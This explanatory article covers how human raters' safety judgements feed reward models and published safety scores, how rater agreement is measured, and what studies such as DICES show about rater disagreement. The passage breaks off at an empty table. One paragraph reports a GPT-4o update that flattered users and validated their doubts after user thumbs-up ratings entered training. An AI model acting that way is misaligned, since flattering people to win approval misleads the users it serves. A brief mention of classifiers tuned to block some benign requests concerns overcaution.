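# Individual preferences of human raters in AI safety ratings, and how stable their disagreements are

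## How human ratings enter model training and safety scores

Companies that build large language models ask people, called raters, annotators or labelers, to judge what the models write. Raters may be online crowdworkers, contractors, medical specialists or ordinary chatbot users. Developers train models on these judgements to make the kinds of answers raters approve of more likely, and also use the judgements to report how safe a finished model is. A safety rating is one rater's judgement of whether a prompt or answer is harmful, or how harmful it is.

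Raters often disagree about the same answer, and developers usually average the ratings or go with the majority. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out that this practice assumes human judgements, suitably combined, give a valid signal of what a model should do. How much this assumption matters depends on what raters are asked and how their answers are used.

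### The forms a judgement takes

In a preference comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, collected such choices. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at every turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply for the helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

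Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of checking. But when it reviewed its most prolific workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so each person's standards carried a good deal of weight. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally, so a fairly close call counted as much as an obvious one.

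When raters use a scale, they judge one response at a time. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, contractors scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). One early question was whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped it because the contractors had to speculate too much about how the text would eventually be used. For example, a toxic paragraph does harm in a chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class.

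Chatbot users also rate answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without training or instructions on what to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the training signals for an update of GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to the ratings. It explains that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

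### From one judgement to a reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key. Reply A recommends a locksmith, and reply B explains how to use a wedge and a rod. A rater picks A. The developer adds the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply to a large dataset of such comparisons. Anthropic's first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. OpenAI sped up the collection by having labelers rank four to nine replies at once, which produces six pairs for four replies and 36 for nine.

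The pairs train a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a reply instead of more text. For each pair, the training procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used computes

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and adjusts the reward model to make the loss smaller. Here r is the score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a rater will make the choice on record. If the model at first scores reply A half a point below reply B, it gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Once training has lifted A to one point above B, the probability is 73% and the loss 0.31. A second rater who prefers B pulls the gap back the other way, and the finished score carries no mark of the split.

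The reward model then replaces the raters. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the language model's earlier behaviour. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The choice about the car can therefore affect how the model answers prompts that no rater saw, such as questions about locked houses and forgotten passwords.

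Bai and colleagues checked whether the scores predict human choices at the right rate. The scores were very well calibrated for helpfulness alone, and slightly underconfident when the data mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. Bai and colleagues conclude that the scores predict users' choices well as long as the crowdworkers represent those users well.

### From one judgement to a safety score

The rater might instead have seen reply B alone and labelled it unsafe. A safety classifier learns from many such labels to assign them itself. Jafari and colleagues give Meta's Llama Guard as an example. A developer can place a classifier between the model and the user and block whatever it flags, so the labels can affect which replies reach the user even if the underlying model never trained on them. The developer also decides how cautious the classifier should be. In its *System Card* (2026) for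 Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it chose a wide safety margin for its cybersecurity classifiers and accepted that they would block some benign requests.

To produce a safety score, a developer assembles prompts, grades the model's responses and publishes the share that pass. Software now does much of the grading, and human ratings are used to check it. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes one such system, Aymara AI, which turns a written safety policy into adversarial prompts and scores the answers with an AI rater validated against human judgments. A person's verdict on the locked car would be one item in the validation set. If the AI rater disagrees with such verdicts too often, the developer adjusts it, which affects the scoring of every model it grades.

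A published safety score can depend on a fine judgement about where harm begins. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts to which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many such answers for their procedural detail, even though many of them discouraged drug use. A grader more sympathetic to harm reduction would have passed some of them, narrowing the gap between the two models.

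### Where people still rate

Developers now use written rules for much of what they left to crowdworkers' intuitions in 2022. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in its constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reasoning models that learn to follow specific policies. Its main metric is a "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that those policies do not forbid. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards because policies and graders change from one release to the next. Google DeepMind notes that the internal safety results in its model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a model misbehave).

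People still take part in the process. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its policy experts also write scenarios in which a Claude model plays a manipulative user over several turns. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric for its risk area, and the experts then read transcripts to see what the percentages don't show. Google has people review what its software flags. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the company expects its automated results to vary, and that its reviewers found the apparent losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or cases that were not egregious.

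Specialists now do some of the hardest ratings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of responses or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. The announcement's compliance scores, such as 92% for difficult mental-health conversations, came from automated evaluations based on written guides to good and bad responses.

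Fewer people may now contribute to each published score than in 2022, but their individual standards still influence the results. An expert who writes a rubric, or whose ratings are used to decide whether an automated grader is good enough, affects every score that the grader gives.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer, or the average of that share over all pairs of raters. It is easy to interpret but can be misleadingly high, because two raters who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they can't recognise a harmful answer.

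Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected if each rater kept the same overall proportions of "safe" and "unsafe" but scattered them over the items at random:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A hypothetical example with 100 responses shows how much the two measures can differ.

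| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 responses out of 100. By chance alone, they would both say "safe" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the responses and both say "unsafe" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%, for an expected agreement of 88.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The low figure makes sense because at least one rater called 11 responses unsafe, but both did so for only one. If the raters had still disagreed on ten responses but each had called half the set unsafe, with 45 responses safe to both and 45 unsafe to both, expected agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Kappa thus depends on how common unsafe responses are as well as on the raters, so comparing kappas from two datasets with different shares of harmful material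 can be misleading.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. For the table above, alpha is 0.12.

For numerical scales, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items. If the items account for a variance of 0.3, differences in the raters' strictness for 0.2 and everything else for 0.5, the ICC is 0.3. Another variant leaves out the variance from strictness, which raises the ICC for the same data to 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. Readers therefore can't properly interpret an ICC without knowing which variant it is.

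Agreement between raters can be very low in real safety ratings. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses to mental-health prompts with a shared rubric. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rubric's factors, below 0.40, the usual minimum for acceptable reliability. On one factor Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning the psychiatrists agreed less than would be expected by chance.

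### What developers have disclosed

In Anthropic's early work, its researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time on average, across about 320 comparisons. People often misquote this figure as the rate at which crowdworkers agreed with one another. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. They also suspected that the sample was unlucky, because their preference model (their term for the reward model) scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

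According to Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who produced OpenAI's InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and a separate group who had not worked on that data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had screened only the first group, partly for skill at spotting harmful outputs, so screening did not guarantee higher agreement. If chance agreement on a choice between two replies is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55, and Anthropic's to about 0.26. None of the three figures measures agreement on safety alone. Anthropic's sample came from a test set that pooled helpfulness with harmlessness, and OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when they rated training data.

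Later studies have not found higher agreement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave comparisons from Anthropic's published dataset to 50 new participants, who matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) asked people to choose between pairs of texts. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.170 with each other and 0.219 with GPT-4, and the study concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable surrogate for human annotators. This is weak support for GPT-4, because when people agree so little, an automated judge can agree with them as often as they agree with each other and still judge poorly.

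Developers rarely publish figures on how often their raters agree. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback in which most methodology sections had no agreement statistics. Anthropic's 2026 card has one paragraph on crowd workers, which covers their tasks, pay and working conditions. OpenAI did report that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, but this range is hard to interpret without the share of responses they found desirable. It corresponds to kappas of 0.42 to 0.54 if that share was half, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if it was 80%.

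The question raters are asked may cause some of their disagreement, which a better coefficient would not explain. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when the researchers asked for a single overall preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. They also warn that some raters have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it.

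Two raters might disagree about whether the reply that refused to name a dose and then explained safer injection is safe. The rater who called it safe may have skimmed past the procedural detail, may have read every word and believe that such advice saves lives, or may have thought the question covered only the dose the user asked for. A developer would want to correct the careless rater, think hard before outvoting the convinced one, and rewrite the instruction for the one who misunderstood it. All three cases lower kappa by the same amount, so the developer cannot tell from kappa alone whether the raters made mistakes, had different preferences or read the question differently.

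## The statistical parts of a disagreement between raters

A common statistical model splits each rating into four parts:

rating = item value + rater severity + rater-by-item preference + occasion variation.

Suppose raters score replies for harm from 0 to 100. The item value of the reply about safer injection is the average score it would get if everyone in the pool rated it many times, which is 60. One rater scores replies 5 points higher than the pool on average, and this difference is the rater's severity. Item value and severity together predict a score of 65. But the rater once worked at a needle exchange, thinks such advice saves lives, and would average 50 on this reply over many readings. The 15-point difference between 65 and 50 is the rater's stable preference about this item. One afternoon the rater skims the reply and enters 57, which is 7 points above their own average for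 it because of occasion variation.

Each part has its own variance over a large set of ratings, and if the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. Generalizability theory is the branch of statistics for estimating these variances. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that researchers use it to find out how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would carry over to other conditions they find equally acceptable. For a safety rating, the other conditions are another rater and another day.

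### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Three of the parts have better-known names from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Sibony and Sunstein explain them with two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. If Judge A gives longer sentences on average, the difference is level noise. If Judge A would sentence the same defendant differently when tired or in a hurry, that variation is occasion noise. The judges may also rank the ten cases differently, perhaps because Judge B is generally lenient but less so with repeat offenders. This is pattern noise. It is often the largest of the three, and Sibony and Sunstein attribute it to people's values, preferences and tastes.

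Writers use "pattern noise" in a wide and a narrow sense. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise the book's formula as

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²,

and count occasion noise as part of pattern noise. The *Los Angeles Review of Books*' review of *Noise* divides pattern noise further, into stable pattern noise and occasion noise. Only stable pattern noise matches the rater-by-item preference in the four-part model. The squares appear because the book measures noise in standard deviations, and a squared standard deviation is a variance.

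In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony insists on the word "unwanted" in the definition of noise. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. When two raters disagree about safer-injection advice, it is far less clear that one of them must be wrong. Calling their disagreement noise doesn't change the arithmetic, but it assumes that the disagreement is unwanted.

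### A framework built for labels

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to the labels people give to machine-learning data. It first assumes that each item has a single true label, then relaxes that assumption. A rater's own truth for an item becomes μ + δ, where μ is the reading the population shares and δ is the rater's stable departure from it. Three further terms affect how reliably the rater expresses that truth: the item's difficulty, the rater's general tendencies, and situational noise such as fatigue or distraction.

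| Part of the rating | Term in *Noise* | Term in the 2026 framework | Variance in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item value | none | shared truth, plus any difficulty that shifts all raters alike | 40 |
| Rater severity | level noise | stable annotator tendency | 15 |
| Rater-by-item preference | stable pattern noise | individual interpretation (δ) | 20 |
| Occasion variation | occasion noise | situational noise | 25 |

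The match is inexact in two ways. First, a difficult item may push everyone towards the same wrong answer, which changes its item value, or it may make everyone waver, which adds occasion variation. Second, the annotator tendency covers more than strictness. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it, and so looks lenient while making mistakes by their own standard.

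Many safety labels are a plain yes or no, so Chew and colleagues add the four parts on a hidden scale and convert the total into the probability of a "yes", much as a reward model converts a gap between scores into the probability of a choice. Suppose a strict rater sits one unit above an average rater on that scale. If the average rater calls a borderline reply unsafe 50% of the time, the strict rater does so 73% of the time. If the average rater calls a reply unsafe 95% of the time, the strict rater does so 98% of the time. The raters differ in severity by the same amount on both replies, but the gap between their rates is 23 percentage points on the first and only 3 on the second. An analyst who works directly with the yes-or-no labels could mistake this uneven gap for a difference in taste about particular replies.

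### What a second rating adds

In most datasets, each rater rates an item only once. An analyst can estimate an item's value by averaging over raters, and a rater's severity by averaging over items. For the rater who entered 57, item value and severity predicted 65, leaving a difference of −8 unexplained. That difference combines a preference of −15 with occasion variation of +7, but the analyst sees only the sum. A rater with no particular view of harm reduction who clicked carelessly could produce the same −8. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because each new rating also combines preference and occasion variation.

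A second rating by the same rater helps separate stable preference from occasion variation, as long as the rater judges afresh and doesn't just remember the first answer. Item value, severity and preference are the same on both occasions, so subtracting one rating from the other leaves only the difference between the two occasion parts. Over many such pairs, the variance of these differences is twice the occasion variance. If the differences have a variance of 50, the occasion variance is 25. If the unexplained remainders from single ratings have a variance of 45, the other 20 comes from preference. This method measures how much stable preference there is in a whole pool of ratings, but a single repeat gives only a rough idea of what one rater thinks of one reply.

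The same difficulty arises with automated judges. *RAR^2* (2026), a training method in which a model grades responses against rubrics, splits the variance of pass-or-fail verdicts into noise in the judge and stable differences between responses. A judge that passes half of a large batch may pass the same half every time, or it may pass each response with a probability of one half. The variance of the verdicts is 0.25 in both cases, but it is all stable in the first and all noise in the second. One round of grading can't distinguish the two, so the method has the judge grade each response several times. Developers who train on single human choices usually skip this check, although *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes stable preferences as a core assumption of such training.

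*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) also could not isolate occasion noise, because it allowed at most one label per annotator and prompt. Its original formula for pattern noise takes the standard deviation of the prompts' average labels, which departs from the usual meaning of the term. If all annotators agreed that 60 statements were plausible and 40 implausible, the formula would give 0.49, although in the four-part model this is variation in item value, with no disagreement. Kejriwal and colleagues noticed the problem and proposed a second formula, based on how much the spread of labels varies from prompt to prompt. It gives zero under full agreement, but it would also give zero if every prompt split its annotators evenly.

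### Two correlations and the gap between them

The variances in the table add up to 100. If a developer picks two raters at random for each item, their ratings share only the item value, so over many items they correlate at 40/100, or 0.40. When the same rater scores an item twice, the two ratings share item value, severity and preference, so they correlate at (40 + 15 + 20)/100, or 0.75. The difference between the two correlations, 0.35, comes from stable differences between raters, with 0.15 from severity and 0.20 from preference. The remaining 0.25, between 0.75 and a perfect correlation of 1, comes from occasion variation.

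Very different pools of raters could have the same between-rater figure of 0.40, because it doesn't depend on how the 45 points divide between preference and occasion variation. If they were all preference, each rater would give the same scores both times. If they were all occasion variation, a rater's two scores would correlate at only 0.55, and severity would be the only stable difference between raters.

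As with the ICC, the figures depend on whether severity is counted. If an analyst follows one fixed pair of raters through many items, severity no longer affects the figures. The between-rater figure rises to 40/85, or 0.47, the within-rater figure falls to 60/85, or 0.71, and the gap between them reflects only preference. Preference comparisons also remove severity, since a strict rater is strict with both replies. Sibony claims in the McKinsey Quarterly interview that relative judgements tend to be less noisy than absolute ones, and this may be part of the reason. Comparisons still include the rater's preferences and occasion variation, so two raters who always choose differently may be equally strict.

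Severity is hard to interpret because a high average may mean that the rater sees more harm, or only that the rater tends to use the upper end of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore treats severity as ambiguous and counts only the rater-by-item part as personal taste.

Psychologists who study appearance have measured both correlations for years. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters' judgements of the gender of unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.79 with each other's and 0.87 with their own repeat ratings, so nearly all of the stable part of their judgements was shared. For dominance, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62. Readers could not tell from the 0.37 alone whether people have different ideas of a dominant face or no firm idea at all.

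Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) estimated these variances separately in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* by having 95 women rate 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks twice, a week apart. Among those who rated by their own taste, differences between faces accounted for 44.7% of the variance, severity for 9.9%, rater-by-item preference for 25.7% and unexplained error for 18.2%. These shares are fairly close to the invented ones in the table. For the artworks, differences between artworks accounted for only 15.9%, while preference rose to 46.5% and error to 22.6%. People disagreed much more about art than about faces, and most of the increase was stable. Raters can therefore agree little with each other and still be reasonably consistent with themselves, though the study doesn't show where safety ratings fall.

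### Averaging over raters and over repeats

Developers who average ratings want to know how closely the average follows the item value. The answer depends on where the extra ratings come from. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* gives a formula for learners in a clinic, each rated by different people on several occasions. In the terms used here it is

reliability = item / [ item + (severity + preference)/raters + occasion/(raters × repeats) ],

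where the named parts stand for their variances. Suppose a developer recruits five new raters for every item and each rates it once. The average has a reliability of 40/(40 + 7 + 5), which is 40/52, or 0.77. If the developer instead asks a single rater five times, repetition shrinks only the occasion part, and the reliability is 40/(40 + 35 + 5), which is 40/80, or 0.50. Even endless repeats would stop at 40/75, or 0.53, because the average would settle on that one person's opinion.

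Kishore finds the same pattern in simulated scores from language models. Running one model five times with the same prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while running three models once each raised it to 0.87. Repeated ratings from the same rater are therefore a poor way to improve an average, but they are the only way to measure how much of a disagreement is stable. A developer could have a small share of items rated twice to measure this and spend the rest of the budget on more raters.

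If the same five people rate every item and the developer only needs to rank the replies, severity shifts all the averages equally and doesn't affect the ranking. Reliability is then 40/49, or 0.82. Kishore distinguishes this relative use of scores from an absolute one, where the level matters, such as when a developer publishes the share of replies below a fixed harm threshold. A strict panel lowers that share for every model it rates.

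An average rating can be highly reliable even when the raters disagree. With 50 new raters per item, the average's reliability would be 0.97, but the ratings of any two of them would still correlate at 0.40. The average would measure very precisely what this pool of people thinks overall, even on replies where almost nobody holds the average view.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for groups. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who consistently apply different standards when judging the tone of political content. Suppose two equally large groups lean in opposite directions on the same replies, and that this accounts for 12 of the 20 points of preference variance. Raters in the same group would correlate at 0.52 and raters in different groups at 0.28. Random pairs would still average 0.40, and each rater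 would still correlate at 0.75 with themselves. An analyst whose model omitted the groups would report all 20 points as personal preference, although only 8 were specific to individual raters.

A consistent misreading also looks like a preference. A rater who thinks the question about the injection reply covers only the dose would probably read it the same way next month and give the same answer. Sibony describes a similar problem in performance reviews, where "an outstanding performer" means different things to different managers even when the form defines the grades. Repeating a rating can reveal carelessness, but finding out whether a rater reads the question unusually or has unusual values requires changing the question or asking the rater for reasons.

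Leder and colleagues asked half of their participants to rate the pictures as they thought other people would. The preference share for faces was 19.2% in that group and 25.7% among those who gave their own taste. For artworks, the shares were 38.2% and 46.5%. The study reports no margins of error for these shares, so the exact differences deserve little weight. Still, safety rating instructions that don't say whether raters should report their own view or guess the public's could add to the apparent spread of tastes.

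Chew and colleagues studied a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. Two months later, the same four judged whether the pooled answers and explanations were valid. Some pairs regularly accepted each other's reasoning more than their general habits predicted, which is consistent with their sharing stable interpretations. Chew and colleagues add that such pairs might merely rely on the same shortcut or have learned from the same guidelines. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth, but their estimates support this only partly. On the model's log-odds scale, the variance was 1.16 for people's general strictness in judging answers, 0.94 for the items and only 0.23 for the particular pairings. Even the largest estimate is uncertain because the study had only four people.

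Using one occasion variance for all items is another simplification. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their choices between pairs of responses after three days. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. An occasion variance of 25 may therefore be an average over clear items, where raters' answers hardly change, and close ones, where they change a lot.

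Finally, the item value is a consensus and may be wrong. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all the simulated model raters. Because they shared it, its effect counted as a real difference between the answers, and the usual reliability and agreement checks did not reveal it. If human raters all mistake a calm, professional tone for safety, their average will include that mistake too. Adding raters or repeating the ratings would not reveal the error.

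### Reading the two agreement figures together

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler way to use repeat ratings that needs no variance estimates. Its reliability-stability matrix sorts a dataset or a single item by whether between-rater and within-rater agreement are each high or low.

| | Low between-rater agreement | High between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
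| **High within-rater agreement** | Varied perspectives, a highly subjective task | Straightforward task, good quality |
| **Low within-rater agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult task, or poor-quality ratings | Systematic errors, or a change in values |

If we know only that raters disagree, we can place the disagreement in the left-hand column but can't tell which cell it belongs in. A developer might want to retain disagreements in the upper left cell and rewrite the items or instructions that produced those in the lower left, so the proposal would be very useful if it worked. It remains a proposal, since Abercrombie and colleagues report that their own experiment failed to validate it.

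The upper left cell of the four-part model would hold personal tastes, group views, differences in severity and consistent misreadings, though Abercrombie and colleagues interpret it as a sign of varied and potentially equally valid perspectives. The lower left cell doesn't distinguish a confusing item from a tired rater. The classification also depends on where the dividing lines are set. The worked example, with figures of 0.40 and 0.75, belongs in the upper left if "high" begins at 0.70 and in the lower left if it begins at 0.80.

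The lower right cell should be empty if the four-part model is right, because anything that two raters' answers share, one rater's two answers also share. Abercrombie and colleagues expect few cases there. The possible causes they mention are chance agreement, spam, and events such as #MeToo that change many people's views between two rounds of rating. Such an event could leave raters agreeing closely within each round but contradicting their own earlier answers. The model would need a fifth part to account for changes that affect everyone's view of an item at once. Leder and colleagues included this part in their analysis and found that it explained at most 0.2% of the variance over a single week.

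## Studies in which many raters judge the same conversations

Most safety datasets contain only three to five ratings per item, too few to show whether a disagreement is between groups of raters or exists within every group. In 2023, researchers at Google published data with at least 40 ratings per conversation, and more than 100 for some. The chatbot in those conversations is long out of date, but researchers were still reanalysing the ratings in 2026, partly to find out how much of the disagreement comes from differences between groups.

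### The 990-conversation study

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, 2023) took 990 conversations from a collection of 8,000 between people and a chatbot. For each conversation, 40 raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" to 24 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. The 96 raters came from two recruitment pools and lived in India or the United States. The team ran the study twice, four months apart, and 19 raters took part both times.

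In about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. A small panel would often miss such a split. Suppose 25 of the 40 raters call a reply safe and 15 call it unsafe. Three raters chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time. In 31% of cases, most of the three will say "unsafe", contrary to the majority of the 40. With five raters, this still happens 26% of the time.

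Two raters of the same conversation gave different answers to about 1.7 of the 24 questions on average. The team turned each rater's answers into a row of 72 zeros and ones, three for each question, and calculated the share of places where two rows differed. The average share was 0.0465, or about 3.3 places, and each question answered differently changes two places. The average number of questions answered differently was 1.1 for two American raters, 2.3 for two Indian raters, 1.3 for two women and 2.1 for two men.

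Fewer than a dozen men may account for a good part of the gaps between the countries and between the sexes. Indian men from the smaller recruitment pool differed from each other on 4.4 questions, compared with 2.0 for Indian men from the larger pool, and the smaller pool had only 12 Indian raters in all. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that raters' backgrounds affect their labels, but wrote that distinguishing good from bad disagreement would take more work.

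### The DICES datasets

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released these ratings together with a new collection. DICES stands for Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. The dataset's first part, DICES-990, combines both rounds of the earlier study and has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The second, DICES-350, has 350 further conversations rated by a different panel of 123 raters, all in the United States. In both parts, the people talking to the chatbot were trying to provoke an unsafe reply.

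Every DICES-350 rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't be due to one group seeing worse material. The team aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories. It then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were less evenly spread, with 49 from Generation Z and 27 from Generation X or older.

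When screening for careless raters, the DICES team also looked for people who disagreed with the others unusually often, and it inspected their answers by hand before excluding anyone. A sincere rater with very unusual standards is still more likely to fail such a check than a conventional one, so the published data may understate the most extreme personal differences.

In DICES-350, which group agrees most depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters gave a larger share of their votes to the most popular answer than any other group did. The two measures treat common answers differently, as kappa and percent agreement do.

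### A split over one conversation

In one DICES-350 conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the person returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The paper suggests that the long history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

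The gap is large, but raters within each group also disagreed a lot. Seven Black raters did not call the conversation unsafe, and nine White raters did. If we count "safe" and "unsure" as one verdict, two random Black raters would agree 56% of the time, two White raters 52%, and one of each 45%. Dividing all 104 raters into Black, White and everyone else explains only about 7% of the variance in who said "unsafe", even though Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate how much background can matter.

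To look for such patterns across the whole dataset, they fitted Bayesian multilevel models to about 101,000 verdicts by 252 raters on 1,340 conversations. A multilevel model gives every rater and every conversation its own baseline, then estimates how much traits such as race or age add. The Bayesian version gives each estimate as a range of probable values. The model predicts each rater's overall verdict on a conversation, which is "unsafe" if the rater answered "unsafe" to any of the 16 to 24 questions. Two raters can therefore agree on 23 of 24 questions and still have opposite verdicts, and two raters with "unsafe" verdicts may have objected to different things.

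Race alone had no clear effect once the model accounted for the other traits, but it mattered in combination with them. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts judged benign to 53% for those they judged extremely harmful, while White raters' chance rose by 11 points. The data included just ten Indigenous raters, so this result may not hold for others.

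Younger raters said "unsafe" more often overall, but older raters said it more often about the conversation on the lynching tree (67% of Generation X or older, compared with 55% of Generation Z). A group's average strictness can therefore be a poor guide to how it rates a particular conversation.

The largest differences were between the phases of data collection, especially for raters who were not White. Homan and colleagues tentatively interpret this as greater sensitivity to harm, because the last phase contained more conversations that experts had labelled unsafe. But the last phase also asked fewer questions and used only American raters, so some of the change among South Asian raters may come from comparing people in India with people in the United States.

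Accounting for demographics did little to reduce the estimated differences in strictness between individual raters. The estimated spread was 2.33 without demographics, 2.46 with them and 2.25 with combinations of race and other traits, and the margins of uncertainty overlap. The comparison is rough because 44 raters had not reported their race. The model adds a rater's baseline to a conversation's baseline but has no term for a rater's personal reaction to a particular conversation. These reactions, the rater-by-item preferences of the four-part model, are therefore included in the error term.

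### How much of a rater's strictness belongs to a group

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, asked the same question of eight datasets, DICES-990 among them. They had gone through 1,062 candidate records to find these eight, the only ones that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. For each dataset they started with the model

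rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + remainder

and measured how much the rater effects varied. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and checked how far that variance fell. In a separate model they added the rater's cultural zone instead. The zones come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, so that Guatemala and the Philippines share a zone.

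| Dataset | What the raters judged | Fall in rater variance: demographics | Fall in rater variance: cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
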